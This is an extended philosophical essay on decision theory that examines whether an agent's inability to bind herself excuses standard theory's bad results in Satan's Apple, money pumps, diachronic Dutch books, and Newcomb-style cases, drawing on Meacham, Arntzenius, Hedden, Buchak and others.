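As Dreier's point about tiny chances of failure shows, binding can't save Eve if she has the same independent chance of lapsing at every offer. She would be safe if the chances shrank quickly enough. Suppose her chance of lapsing is one in ten million at the first offer after her planned stopping point, and halves with each later offer. These chances add up to one in five million, so she will very probably never lapse. In general, with independent chances, she will take only finitely many extra pieces if the chances have a finite sum, and infinitely many if they don't.

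With finitely many choices, an imperfect lock can be nearly as good as a perfect one. If the chance of lapsing at each offer is one in ten million, the chance of lapsing at all over a thousand offers is about one in 10,000. Or suppose the causal decision theorist in the two-day Newcomb case has a lock that fails 1% of the time, and the predictor is right 99% of the time whether or not the lock fails. Using the lock is then worth 0.99 × $990,000 + 0.01 × $11,000 = $980,210, far more than the $50,000 for going home.

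In Eve's case, the agents who "cannot bind themselves" include even people with very strong wills or excellent locks, unless their chances of failure are zero or shrink fast enough. Probably no real agent meets that standard, but real agents never get infinitely many offers.

### The Binding Principle

Meacham turns the defence into a general principle, which he calls the Binding Principle. It holds that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory of decision making if the result arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The wording is Meacham's. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest the principle without stating it, but they confirmed to him in correspondence that he had understood their position.

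In Satan's Apple, standard decision theory leads Eve to disaster only when she cannot bind herself, so by the Binding Principle the disaster doesn't count against the theory.

Elga pointed out to Meacham that the principle needs a restriction. Under one possible rule, agents should maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimise it if they can't. This rule gives absurd results only for agents who can't bind themselves, but everyone would still count those results against it. Meacham suggests limiting the principle to rules of a standard form, whose prescriptions depend only on the agent's present credences, present utilities and available options. He says that these do not settle whether she can bind herself, so the absurd rule falls outside the principle.

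The restriction may still be too weak. Suppose a rule required agents to minimise expected utility whenever they were *certain* that they couldn't bind themselves. An agent's certainties are among her credences, so this rule has the standard form. If agents are never wrong about their abilities, the rule harms only those who can't bind themselves, so the principle would excuse it. A defender could exclude this rule too, perhaps by ruling out any special treatment of agents who think they can't bind themselves. But the need for such exceptions suggests that a bad result can be the rule's fault even when binding would prevent it.

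### A different decision problem

Meacham's main objection is that adding the ability to bind changes the case. The acts available to an agent are part of her decision problem, so if Eve could bind herself, she would face a different problem. Standard theory gives a good result in that problem, but this doesn't answer the complaint, which was about its result in the original one.

The ability to bind oneself is worth having, but that doesn't help defend the theory. Meacham compares it to omniscience. An omniscient agent would never make an unlucky bet, but that doesn't entitle anyone to ignore a theory's strange results for agents who aren't omniscient.

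A defender might answer that comparing the two cases is a way of finding out what went wrong. If adding one ability removes the disaster and everything else stays the same, then the lack of that ability looks like the cause. But one can run the same test on the rule. The table shows how much utility Eve gets in four versions of Satan's Apple:

| | Eve can bind herself | Eve cannot bind herself |
|---|---|---|
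| She maximises expected utility at each decision | Almost 1 | −9 |
| She takes the first million pieces and refuses the rest | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

Eve is ruined only if she maximises expected utility *and* cannot bind herself. Changing either condition prevents her ruin, so the comparison gives no reason to blame one rather than the other.

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) compares testing decision theories to testing medicines. An experimenter varies one thing, controls for the rest and sees what happens. Greene treats the idealisations in decision theory as controls, which separate the effects of an act or a theory from the effects of factors such as false beliefs and limited cognitive abilities. Someone who accepts the Binding Principle could propose controlling for the inability to bind as well.

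But controlling for an ability means comparing agents who are alike in that respect, and they may all lack it. Among agents who can't bind themselves, the rule makes a difference of almost 10 units of utility in Satan's Apple. Suppose a drug harms only patients who lack a certain enzyme. A trial on patients who have the enzyme would find no harm, but a doctor whose patient lacks it would still have good reason to prescribe something else.

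### The parallel with randomised acts

Meacham supports his objection with an older dispute about causal decision theory. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper describe a man who must spend the next day in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has an appointment with him in one of them, arranged weeks earlier on the basis of a very reliable prediction of where he would go. Deciding on either city gives the man strong evidence that Death will be there, so causal decision theory then gives him a reason to prefer the other.

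The problem tends to disappear if the man can perform a *mixed act*, which means leaving the choice to chance. If he tosses a fair coin that Death can't predict, he has a 50% chance of surviving. Meacham considers three ways supporters of causal decision theory might use this to defend it.

They might say that people can perform mixed acts. Meacham thinks this is implausible, because people don't generally have the devices needed to randomise, and it is hard to see how they could do it without them. Or they might say that decision theory applies only to agents who can randomise. But then the theory would lose much of its interest, since people want to know what agents like themselves should do.

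The remaining defence is what Meacham calls the Mixed Acts Principle. Under this principle, which parallels the Binding Principle, a theory's counterintuitive results are not a reason to reject it if they arise only for agents without access to mixed acts. Meacham finds this implausible because the coin changes the problem so much. The man originally had two options, and now he has infinitely many, one for every way of dividing the probability between the two cities. He also had almost no chance of surviving before, because Death was so good at predicting him, but Death can't predict how the coin will land.

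The parallel won't persuade anyone who accepts both principles. The cases also differ in that the coin works only if Death's powers have a limit, whereas Eve's lock works without any change to the apple, the penalty or Satan's offers. A defender could say that the lock changes only Eve, and so stays closer to the original case. But a lock's value can also depend on the rest of the world, as in the two-day Newcomb case, where the lock is valuable only because the predictor can take it into account. And even Eve can't work out what to do without the lock just from knowing what she should do if she had it.

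### When no rule could do better

Meacham accepts a related excuse based on "ought implies can", the maxim that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. Applied to decision theories, the maxim suggests that a theory isn't at fault for failing to avoid a bad result if *no* rule could avoid it without binding. Meacham thinks the Binding Principle may get some of its appeal from being confused with this excuse.

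The Damascus case shows how the excuse works for mixed acts. Without a coin, the man will almost certainly die whatever rule he follows, so his death doesn't count against any of them. But the instability of his decision doesn't arise on evidential decision theory, so "ought implies can" excuses causal decision theory for the death but not for the instability.

Eve's inability to bind herself would excuse standard theory in Satan's Apple only if every rule led her to ruin without binding. Meacham constructs a rule, cohesive decision theory, on which an agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do. It allows Eve to stop after some finite number of pieces. He also cites proposals by Gauthier, McClennen and the philosopher Michael Bratman, on which an agent who has planned to stop at a certain point should, under certain conditions, carry out the plan. Since such rules exist,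 Eve could have avoided ruin without binding herself.

In the ordinary sense of "can", Eve can refuse piece 1,000,001, because nobody is forcing her to eat it. A defender might reply that she cannot *rationally* refuse, and that a rule which requires her to act irrationally doesn't count, but whether refusing is irrational is what's in dispute. Whatever rule she believes in, she can't control today what she will do about tomorrow's pieces. But a decision theory applies to each decision as she comes to it, and refusing is an option every time.

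A better reply is that the other rules have counterintuitive results of their own. When Eve refuses piece 1,000,001, she gives up something she wants and gets nothing in return, because her refusal doesn't make her any more likely to refuse the next piece. The loss is tiny, since all the pieces after the first million are together worth 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ to her, while the Garden is worth 10. But supporters of standard theory object to any such loss, however small, and in other cases keeping to an old plan could mean losing much more.

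Meacham's conclusion is compatible with this reply. He grants that his own rules have counterintuitive consequences, and that some form of standard theory may still be the most plausible overall. He claims only that the disasters count against it. The disagreement over the Binding Principle is therefore only about whether Eve's ruin has any weight in choosing a theory. It has none under the principle and some on Meacham's view, though other considerations could outweigh it. The arguments so far favour Meacham, because they give no reason to think the weight is zero, but they don't show how large it is.

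### Other responses to Satan's Apple

Someone who rejects the Binding Principle can still defend standard decision theory in other ways. In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, Bales defends causal decision theory against two arguments that judge it by how its followers fare, and asks what such an argument would need to succeed. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* suggests that money-pump arguments may be invalid. If they are, one could accept that Eve's choices add up to a loss without saying that she or her theory is defective.

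Others use "binding" for something closer to a rule of choice. The philosopher Pruss describes it as treating one's choice as a choice between strategies and then sticking to the chosen strategy no matter what. He thinks this is a good way to handle paradoxes like Satan's Apple. He may be right, but the advice can be understood in two ways. If Eve sticks to her strategy because she has no other option, she is bound in the sense Arntzenius and colleagues intend. If she has other options and sticks to it anyway, she is making a resolute choice, and at piece 1,000,001 she departs from standard theory. A defender of standard theory can take credit for the result only in the first case.

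The ability to bind oneself would be useful well beyond puzzles about infinity. Schwarz notes that game theory is full of rational agents who do badly because they can't make credible threats or assurances. He adds that, according to McClennen, Lara Buchak and others, binding would also protect certain kinds of agents from a sure loss over a series of decisions. This makes it awkward for supporters of standard theory to appeal to the Binding Principle, because defenders of a rival theory could offer the same excuse if its followers lose money only when they can't bind themselves.

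### Do ideally rational agents need these abilities?

Schwarz is more sympathetic than Meacham to the idea behind the 2004 defence. In a 2022 blog post, he says he is somewhat sympathetic to the conclusion that an ideally rational agent needs to be able to bind herself. He agrees with Meacham that this resembles the suggestion that such an agent needs to be able to randomise, but he had already endorsed that suggestion in *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015).

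That paper is about the absentminded driver, a puzzle that shows why randomising could matter. A driver will pass two exits that look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he can't randomise, he will do the same thing at each exit. Always leaving gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1. If he can continue with probability *b* at each exit, the plan is worth

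4 × b(1 − b) + 1 × b² = 4b − 3b²

This reaches its maximum of 4/3 when *b* is 2/3. A suitably biased coin is therefore worth 1/3 to him, even though it gives him no information about where he is.

Being able to randomise doesn't solve every problem of this type, however. Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, observes that on one interpretation of the puzzle, the driver's decision remains unstable even when he can randomise.

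If ideally rational agents need a capacity to bind themselves, the 2004 defence has to change. Arntzenius and colleagues say that rational people should welcome this capacity, but that lacking it is not a deficiency in rationality. Schwarz overstates their view by attributing to them the claim that ideal rationality requires it. They consider Eve perfectly rational even though she lacks a useful ability, whereas on the view that Schwarz finds attractive, she is less than ideally rational if she can't bind herself.

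This second account is attractive because theories of rationality often idealise. Standard theory applies to agents whose credences obey the laws of probability, and nobody faults the theory when people with inconsistent credences make bad bets. Perhaps Eve's ruin shouldn't count against it either.

But those people do badly because they don't meet the theory's requirements, and Eve does. In Meacham's formulation, the theory applies to anyone with probabilistic credences, a utility function and a definite set of available acts, all of which Eve has. To exclude her, one would have to add that the agent must be able to bind herself, and then people who can't would get no advice from the theory.

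Appealing to what an ideal agent would do doesn't justify the theory's advice to Eve either. An ideal agent would bind herself at the start and then just carry out her plan, like Schwarz's automaton, so she would make no decision at piece 1,000,001 for Eve to imitate. If Eve imitated her *behaviour*, Eve would refuse the piece, which is the opposite of what standard theory requires.

Imitating an ideal agent can be a mistake for someone who lacks that agent's abilities. A strong swimmer may sensibly sail without a life jacket on a calm day, but someone who can't swim should wear one. So Eve can't infer what to do from the fact that a more capable agent would be safe.

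Arntzenius and colleagues have their own reason not to restrict decision theory to agents who can bind themselves. They consider avoiding the puzzles by limiting the theory's scope, for instance by excluding decisions with infinitely many options, but regard this as a last resort because such limits seem ad hoc. Excluding agents who can't bind themselves would limit the theory far more. Standard theory would not apply even to an agent who has to decide on Monday whether to take $50,000 or play Newcomb's game.

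## Do money pumps still support standard theory?

Supporters of standard decision theory often defend it by pointing out that people who violate it can lose money for certain. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such cases to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, that is, each condition an agent's preferences must meet for her to maximise expected utility. But these people could usually keep their money if they could bind themselves, and Arntzenius and colleagues excuse Eve on that ground. If the excuse works for her, it may also work for people who violate the theory, and then their losses would not support the theory.

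### Three pies

Suppose a customer prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry, and cherry to apple, and would pay several cents for the pie they prefer in each pair. Standard theory rules this out because no three numbers can represent circular preferences.

The customer has an apple pie. A baker offers to swap it for a cherry pie if she pays one cent. If she accepts, he will offer to swap the cherry pie for a blueberry pie for another cent, and then the blueberry pie for an apple pie for a third cent. The offers stop as soon as she refuses one. She can end up with:

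- the apple pie, having paid nothing
- a cherry pie, having paid 1 cent
- a blueberry pie, having paid 2 cents
- an apple pie, having paid 3 cents

A naive chooser ignores how she will choose later. She accepts every offer, because each one gets her a pie she prefers to the one she has. She ends up with an apple pie again, three cents poorer, and the baker can repeat the offers. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example in which a dean collects $20 each time a professor swaps one job contract for another.

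A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last offer. She knows that if she had the blueberry pie, she would pay to swap it for an apple pie. So if she accepted the blueberry pie, she would end up with an apple pie, having paid three cents, and she would rather keep the cherry pie. She pays one cent for the cherry pie and stops, with a pie she prefers to the one she started with.

A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it. She has no best plan, because for each of the four outcomes there is another that she prefers. But she can at least rule out paying three cents to get back what she started with. If she plans to stop at blueberry, she will refuse the last offer, even though by then she would rather pay for the apple pie.

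### Pumps that work on people who look ahead

The sophisticated chooser escaped because refusing an offer ended the offers. *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) describes a version by the philosopher Tom Dougherty that removes this escape. The customer starts with one pie of each kind, and the baker makes three offers whatever she does. He offers a blueberry pie for a cherry pie, then an apple pie for a blueberry pie, then a cherry pie for an apple pie. Hedden's fee is ten cents per swap, but one cent is enough.

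If her preference between two pies doesn't depend on what else she has, she will accept the second and third swaps whatever she did before. She can therefore foresee that refusing the first swap would leave her with an apple pie and two cherry pies, and two cents poorer. She would rather have one pie of each kind and be three cents poorer, so she accepts all three swaps and ends up with the pies she started with.

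Wlodek Rabinowicz had earlier found another pump that works on agents who reason backwards. Critics can object that this reasoning requires an agent to trust that she would choose rationally later, even at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, reply that the objection doesn't apply if backward reasoning implies that she should end the series at every point.

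A pump of this kind needs only three steps. The baker offers the customer an apple pie for one cent. If she refuses, he will offer her a free blueberry pie. If she refuses that too, she can choose between a free cherry pie and a free apple pie. She would choose the cherry pie at the last step, so she would take the blueberry pie at the second. That makes the first step a choice between an apple pie for one cent and a free blueberry pie, and she pays the cent. Yet she could have had the apple pie for free by refusing twice and then choosing it.

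A resolute chooser would do that. Gustafsson excludes her by assuming Decision-Tree Separability, on which whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that this is very restrictive, because it stops an agent from looking at the final outcomes and committing to a plan. Arntzenius and colleagues make a similar assumption when they claim that Eve has no reason to keep to her plan at piece 1,000,001. So defenders of standard theory can't easily drop this assumption to escape the difficulty that follows.

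### Does Eve's excuse cover the customer?

If the customer could bind herself, she could refuse all three swaps, or lock herself into taking the free apple pie. The defence of Eve seems to apply to each of her choices, because each gets her what she prefers among the results she can expect. If there are no further standards for a series of choices, she can say that she lost money because she could not bind herself.

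Hedden lists Satan's Apple alongside the three pies and points out that binding would prevent the loss in both. Arntzenius and colleagues do not extend their excuse to circular preferences, but it is hard to avoid inferring that they would have to, because the excuse mentions neither infinity nor the structure of the agent's preferences. Meacham's Binding Principle would likewise protect a theory that permitted circular preferences, if the theory gave bad results only for agents who can't bind themselves.

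A defender of standard theory could reply that Eve's choices are each rational and the customer's are not, because the customer's preferences are irrational to begin with. That may be true, but the money pump was supposed to show that those preferences are irrational, so the defender needs another argument against them.

There is at least one such argument. Suppose the baker puts the three pies on the counter and lets the customer take one for free. Whichever she takes, she would rather have one of the others. Eve has the same trouble with her list of apple pieces, but only because she has infinitely many lists to choose from, whereas the customer has just three pies. The customer makes only one choice, so being able to bind her later choices would not help her.

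### Judging bets as a package

A Dutch book might also reveal a flaw that has nothing to do with whether an agent can bind herself. Arntzenius and colleagues think the best version of the argument, which they adapt from the philosopher David Christensen, treats the loss as only a symptom of conflicting judgements. Someone who judges each bet in a package favourable is committed to judging the whole package favourable, but she can work out that the package is certain to lose money. Her judgements conflict even if nobody ever offers her the bets.

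The argument needs the Bet Agglomeration Principle, which says that anyone who judges each bet in a package favourable on its own is committed to judging the whole package favourable. A bet is favourable on its own if adding it would raise the agent's expected gain no matter which other bets from the package she accepted.

A package of finitely many bets with definite expected gains is provably favourable, because adding the bets one at a time raises the total expected gain at each step. With infinitely many bets there is no last step, and the whole package may not be an improvement even though each addition is. Eve's apple is an example.

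Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch books have no force in infinite cases, but leave open how much force Dutch books have in finite ones. If they are right, McGee's bets do not show that utilities must be bounded, and Gabriel's bets on the planets do not show that his credences are defective.

This reply is better than the appeal to binding, because it explains why a set of sensible judgements can lead to a disastrous package. It also doesn't excuse someone whose credences at a single time lead her to approve each of a finite set of losing bets. But it doesn't help much with the customer and the pies. Each of Dougherty's three swaps is an improvement by her own preferences, yet together they leave her worse off. Insisting that three improvements must leave her better off assumes that preferences can't be circular, which the money pump was meant to prove.

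### Are finite cases safe?

Gretel makes only two bets and is certain to lose money, yet she never judges both favourable at the same time. She favours only the first before she learns which part of the board the dart is in, and only the second afterwards. The Bet Agglomeration Principle therefore doesn't apply to them, and if she did nothing wrong, her excuse must be that she couldn't commit.

One can compare her with an agent who violates conditionalization, the rule that when someone learns a fact, her new credences should equal her previous credences conditional on that fact. The philosopher David Lewis defended the rule with a diachronic Dutch book, one whose bets are spread over time.

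For example, suppose a woman is 50% confident that her barometer will fall tonight, and 50% confident that it will rain tomorrow if the barometer falls. But she doesn't follow the rule, and if the barometer falls she will become 75% confident of rain. A bookmaker who knows this offers her three bets:

- Tonight, she bets against rain. If the barometer falls, she receives 50 cents, and then pays $1 if it rains. Otherwise the bet is off.
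- Also tonight, she wins 10 cents if the barometer falls and loses 10 cents if it doesn't.
- Tomorrow morning, if the barometer has fallen, she can pay 75 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains.

Each bet is fair by her credences at the time, and the bookmaker could add a fraction of a cent to make it attractive. If the barometer falls, the $1 she may owe and the $1 she may win cancel out, and she loses 15 cents. If it doesn't fall, she loses 10 cents. She could have avoided this sure loss by binding herself to refuse the ticket.

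Gretel loses money in much the same way, but she *obeys* conditionalization. If her inability to commit excuses her, it seems to excuse the woman with the barometer too, and Lewis's argument fails.

A defender might reply that Gretel's case involves infinity after all, because the board has infinitely many parts. With finitely many possibilities, someone who has probabilistic credences, follows conditionalization, forgets nothing and values bets by their expected payoff will not make a series of bets that is certain to lose. So the defender could treat a sure loss as a sign of irrationality in finite cases only. This position is reasonable, but it excuses Gretel because the board is infinite and no longer relies on the excuse about binding. The defender must also explain why the number of parts matters to someone who makes two bets.

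Arntzenius and colleagues have a particular reason to resist diachronic Dutch books. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen used one to defend the Reflection Principle, the principle that an agent's present credence in something should equal the credence she expects to have in it later. Gretel violates this principle because she is certain her credence that the dart is in the region will soon rise.

Gabriel can even choose what to believe. Suppose he divides the planets into groups of five, each containing exactly one odd-numbered planet, and asks God which group contains the chosen one. Whatever the answer, his credence that God chose an odd-numbered planet will be 1/5. He could give himself any other fraction as his credence by grouping the planets differently. Arntzenius and colleagues admit that this is counterintuitive and count it against their view.

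### Hedden's answer

Hedden argues that foreseeable losses over time never prove irrationality by themselves. He calls the phenomenon *diachronic tragedy*, where an agent's preferences lead her to take a series of actions even though, at every point, she would prefer some other series she could have taken.

One of his examples adapts Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman. At 20 the nobleman is a fervent leftist, but he knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of his future inheritance to left-wing causes. At 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. At each age, he thinks donating is worthwhile whether or not he donates at the other. But the two donations cancel out, and at both ages he would prefer making neither to making both.

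Hedden compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma whose prisoners are the same person at two different times. The two friends in the ticket game are in a similar position. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that even if the friends could talk and agree to stick, each would still pay when the time came, unless they valued keeping agreements for its own sake.

Hedden reconstructs the reasoning behind money pumps as the *No Way Out Argument*, on which preferences are irrational if they can put someone in a position where, whatever she does, she will have done something she ought not. The nobleman seems to be in that position. He ought to make each donation, because he prefers to at the time, but he ought not to perform the series of both donations.

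Hedden denies that the last part makes sense. On his view, an agent's options at a given time are only the decisions she can make then. Advice is useless to someone who can't follow it, or who doesn't believe she can. If a hiker doubts that she can get across a raging creek, it would be odd to call her irrational for looking for another crossing, even if she could have made it. Similarly, the nobleman at 20 can't decide what he will do at 60. The series is not an option for him at any time, so it is not something he ought or ought not to do.

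This view, *time-slice rationality*, excuses Eve and Gretel. It also implies that the losses of the woman with the barometer and the customer with the pies don't prove them irrational, though their attitudes could still be irrational for other reasons. Hedden notes that philosophers have been inconsistent in using such losses to condemn circular preferences while being reluctant to condemn Eve's.

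DiGiovanni restates the view in a blog post. He treats "0-you" and "1-you", the same person at two times, as separate decision-makers who may share values but have different evidence. 0-you can refuse an offer because she predicts that 1-you will choose badly, and if she can bind 1-you, she should. But 1-you isn't obliged to do something merely because 0-you intended it. If they bring about a loss together, he blames 0-you's inability to bind 1-you, not 1-you's choice.

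He also considers the objection that people get their future selves to do unwelcome things all the time. He answers that in ordinary cases the earlier self changes what the later self wants. For example, someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to turn back. This seems right, but it means that many real people are less like strangers to their later selves than the time-slice view suggests.

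Lenman (2017), in *Reasons without Humans*, objects that Hedden leaves out most of what practical reasoning is for. Hedden treats stable intentions, like a good memory, as useful but not required by rationality. Lenman replies that, on such a theory, all that matters is getting the right answer. He imagines Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and decisions at random and by a fluke is always right. It would be odd to call her rational. He adds that no one achieves the aims of practical reason, such as living a life one can look back on with approval, at a single moment.

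Hedden could accept that people's aims extend over time and still say that people can pursue those aims only through the decision they currently face. The young nobleman may care about his whole life and still be unable to control what he decides at 60. Lenman's objection would have more force if he could show that adopting a plan gives a person's later self a reason to follow it.

### Why do these losses look irrational?

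If Hedden is right, we need an explanation of why it seems so foolish to pay for a swap and then pay to swap back. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, offers one using two game shows.

In one game show, box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. The contestant slightly prefers the beach, so she puts a $50 voucher in box B. She then changes her mind, takes box A and loses the voucher. In another game show, she prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise, and knows from the roll of a die that there is a five in six chance that the ranch holiday is in box B. She puts the voucher in box B, learns that the ranch holiday is in box A, and takes box A. She forgoes $50 in both shows, but she seems irrational only in the first, where she changes her mind.

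Doody suggests the difference is whether she could have hidden her misfortune. If she had taken the beach holiday, nobody would have known that her preferences had changed, whereas on the other show everyone could see that her bet had failed. He thinks people want to be able to tell a flattering but plausible story about themselves, because others prefer to cooperate with people who are predictable and don't lose bets. A contestant who reveals her change of mind for little benefit acts against a desire she has at that moment, so she can be irrational without breaking any rule about sequences.

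Doody acknowledges that the evolutionary part of this explanation is speculative. Agents who care only about money are also a problem for the explanation, since they too seem foolish when someone pumps them. Doody replies that intuitions about such agents are not fully trustworthy.

He also observes that when two choices come one right after the other, it is hard to imagine that the agent couldn't have settled both at once. So people may judge her as if she could have bound herself, even in a story where she couldn't. This could explain some of the intuitive force of money pumps, which usually involve a quick series of trades.

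Thoma (2017) argues in *Advice for the Steady* that money-pump arguments depend on an ambiguity about what counts as success, and that they fail if success means getting the outcomes one prefers. In the baker's first series of offers, the customer ends up with an apple pie for three cents, which she likes less than a free apple pie. But she likes the free apple pie less than a cherry pie for one cent, the cherry pie less than a blueberry pie for two cents, and the blueberry pie less than the apple pie for three cents. So her preferences give her no more reason to regret the last outcome than any of the others.

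The problem seems to be that she wanted the three cents and got nothing for them. Thoma therefore proposes to measure success by more basic desires, such as the desire for money. But the customer can then avoid the loss without giving up her circular preferences, by refusing to act on them at a crucial moment or changing them for a while. Thoma argues that these ways out are unattractive only to people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. The core requirements of standard theory bind those people, but instrumental rationality, which concerns taking good means to one's ends, is more permissive for everyone else.

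According to Thoma, money pumps still support standard theory, but only for agents who have a particular desire. Agents without it can avoid exploitation even if they neither bind themselves nor obey the theory.

### A rival theory that can use the excuse

The excuse also matters to defenders of rivals to expected utility theory. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility theory, which lets agents give extra weight to bad outcomes. Her example agent, Rhoda, starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, she adds the gain in utility multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. A fair coin toss for 100 or nothing is therefore worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 to her, and she would rather have 50 for certain.

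Rhoda can turn down free information. In an invented example, she can choose between a certain 100 and a gamble with an 80% chance of 100, an 18% chance of 150 and a 2% chance of 0. The gamble is worth 0.98² × 100 + 0.18² × 50 = 97.66 to her, so she prefers the certain 100. An ordinary expected utility maximiser would take the gamble, because its expected utility is 107.

Now someone offers to tell Rhoda whether the 80% chance came up, and to add 1 to whatever she gets if she listens. If it came up, both options give her 100 plus the bonus. If it didn't, the gamble offers a 90% chance of 150, which is worth 0.9² × 150 = 121.5 to her before the bonus, so she will choose it over the certain 100. She can foresee this, so listening amounts to accepting the gamble plus the bonus, which together are worth 98.66 to her. She therefore refuses to listen and takes the certain 100. But if she had listened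 and then kept to the certain option, she would have had 101 whatever happened.

The philosopher Rachael Briggs argues that this makes Rhoda irrational, because she passes up a strategy that is certain to do better. Buchak replies that the better strategy is not available to Rhoda. Before she listens, she can't choose what she will do afterwards, and once she has refused, it is too late. Briggs answers that a strategy can be available even if it isn't available at any single time, since Rhoda could perform each act in it.

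Buchak thinks the answer depends on what an agent is. If an agent is a series of time-slices, it makes sense for Rhoda to treat her later choices as fixed, as sophisticated choosers do. But then her two selves are like two people who each do their best and together get a poor result, and neither is irrational. If an agent is instead a single person who acts over time, Rhoda can choose resolutely, listen and keep to the certain option. Buchak concedes that a naive Rhoda would be irrational, but holds that a sophisticated or resolute Rhoda would not be.

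Anyone who excuses Lin for paying $50 to avoid learning what her ticket had won will find it hard to condemn Rhoda. Both avoid information because they foresee how they would react to it, and both could do better by committing in advance. A supporter of standard theory can still object to how Rhoda weighs risks, but needs a reason other than her loss.

Buchak allows that one can reject her theory by accepting sophisticated choice and insisting that it is irrational to end up with a strategy that is certain to be worse than another. But Gretel is a sophisticated chooser too, and she would certainly have been $1 better off if she had refused both bets. Anyone who uses this argument against Rhoda must also call Gretel irrational, or else restrict the argument to cases without infinities and justify the restriction.

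## Does the excuse favour evidential over causal decision theory?

Causal and evidential decision theorists can both blame some of their losses on being unable to commit. Meacham argues that this excuse would help evidential decision theorists more. The ability to commit would keep them from ending up poor in two well-known cases, but it would not keep causal decision theorists from losing in one version of Newcomb's problem.

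### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers in Newcomb's problem end up far richer on average than two-boxers. A causal decision theorist knows this and takes both boxes anyway. Gibbard and Harper imagine someone asking her, "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" If both sides expect the followers of one theory to end up richer, and the agents care only about money, that seems to be a reason to prefer the theory. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument.

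Causal decision theorists usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. If someone good at predicting behaviour gives a fortune to everyone she expects to act irrationally, irrational people will be rich.

Meacham finds this answer consistent but weak. It shows that causal decision theorists can explain the one-boxers' wealth without changing their minds, which is unsurprising, since they already believed one-boxing was irrational. It also won't persuade evidential decision theorists. They think that if an act reliably goes with getting a million dollars, it is the rational act, so nobody can predictably reward irrationality in this way.

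A better reply would be a case in which evidential decision theorists end up poorer than causal decision theorists. Such cases are hard to construct. Punishing the act that evidential decision theory favours doesn't work, because an evidential decision theorist who knows about the punishment will favour a different act. Lewis (1981) concluded in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that there was no case of the kind he wanted, as Wells recounts in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. Others think they have found such cases.

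### Seeing what is in the boxes

Gibbard and Harper make both boxes transparent. The predictor fills them as before, but the agent sees what they contain before she chooses. A causal decision theorist still takes both. An evidential decision theorist now does the same, because her choice no longer gives her any evidence about the contents. Taking both gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if she sees the million, and $1,000 instead of nothing if she sees that the first box is empty. The predictor foresees this, so both theorists nearly always find the first box empty and leave with $1,000.

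Someone who takes only the first box *whatever she sees* will nearly always see a million dollars in it. Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, calls such people insane and denies that their wealth shows them to be rational. His description is disputable, since functional decision theory, a newer rival to both standard theories, also recommends taking one box here, as Schwarz notes. But an evidential decision theorist can't defend that choice, and she too must explain why she isn't rich.

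Meacham stipulates that no one may play who would take both boxes if she saw the million but only the first box if she saw that it was empty. Such a person would make a correct prediction impossible.

Suppose the evidential decision theorist can bind herself before she sees the boxes. Her choice is then still evidence about what they contain, as in the original problem, so she binds herself to taking the first box. Only evidential decision theorists who can't bind themselves end up poor, so by the Binding Principle their poverty doesn't count against the theory.

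If she can't bind herself, she may pay to stay ignorant instead. Wells describes a version in which she must look inside the opaque box unless she pays a fee. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, she expects $900,000 if she chooses without looking and $101,000 if she looks. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look.

Arntzenius thinks something is wrong with a theory on which an agent can foresee how learning more will change her ranking of her options. He imagines a friend who shares the agent's values and initial credences but has since learned more. The friend isn't allowed to share the information but can give advice, and surely the agent should follow it. She should trust her better-informed future self in the same way. But the evidential decision theorist knows that anyone who has seen inside the boxes will advise her to take both, and she binds herself not to.

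If he is right, her need to bind herself comes from a fault in her theory. Arntzenius sets aside cases involving infinity here. He has to, because Gretel also knows how new information will change her mind, yet he and his co-authors excused her in 2004.

### Ten baseball games

Arntzenius also describes a case in which causal decision theorists seem to come out ahead. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play a series of games, each of which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning. The agent must bet on one team in every game:

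| | Yankees win | Red Sox win | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 |

Over ten games, always betting on the Yankees gains $7 on average, and always betting on the Red Sox loses $7 on average. But just before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

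If the predictor says an evidential decision theorist will win her bet, she reasons that a winning bet pays $2 on the Red Sox and $1 on the Yankees, so she bets on the Red Sox. If the predictor says she will lose, she reasons that a losing bet costs $1 on the Red Sox and $2 on the Yankees, so she again bets on the Red Sox. She therefore bets on the Red Sox in all ten games, and expects to win once, lose nine times and lose $7 overall.

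A causal decision theorist ignores the announcements, because they have no influence on the games. She always bets on the Yankees and expects to end up $7 ahead. Arntzenius explains the difference by pointing out that bets on the Yankees win 90% of the time and bets on the Red Sox win 10% of the time. It is therefore a mistake to ask which bet is better if it wins and which is better if it loses, and then combine the answers as though both bets were equally likely to win.

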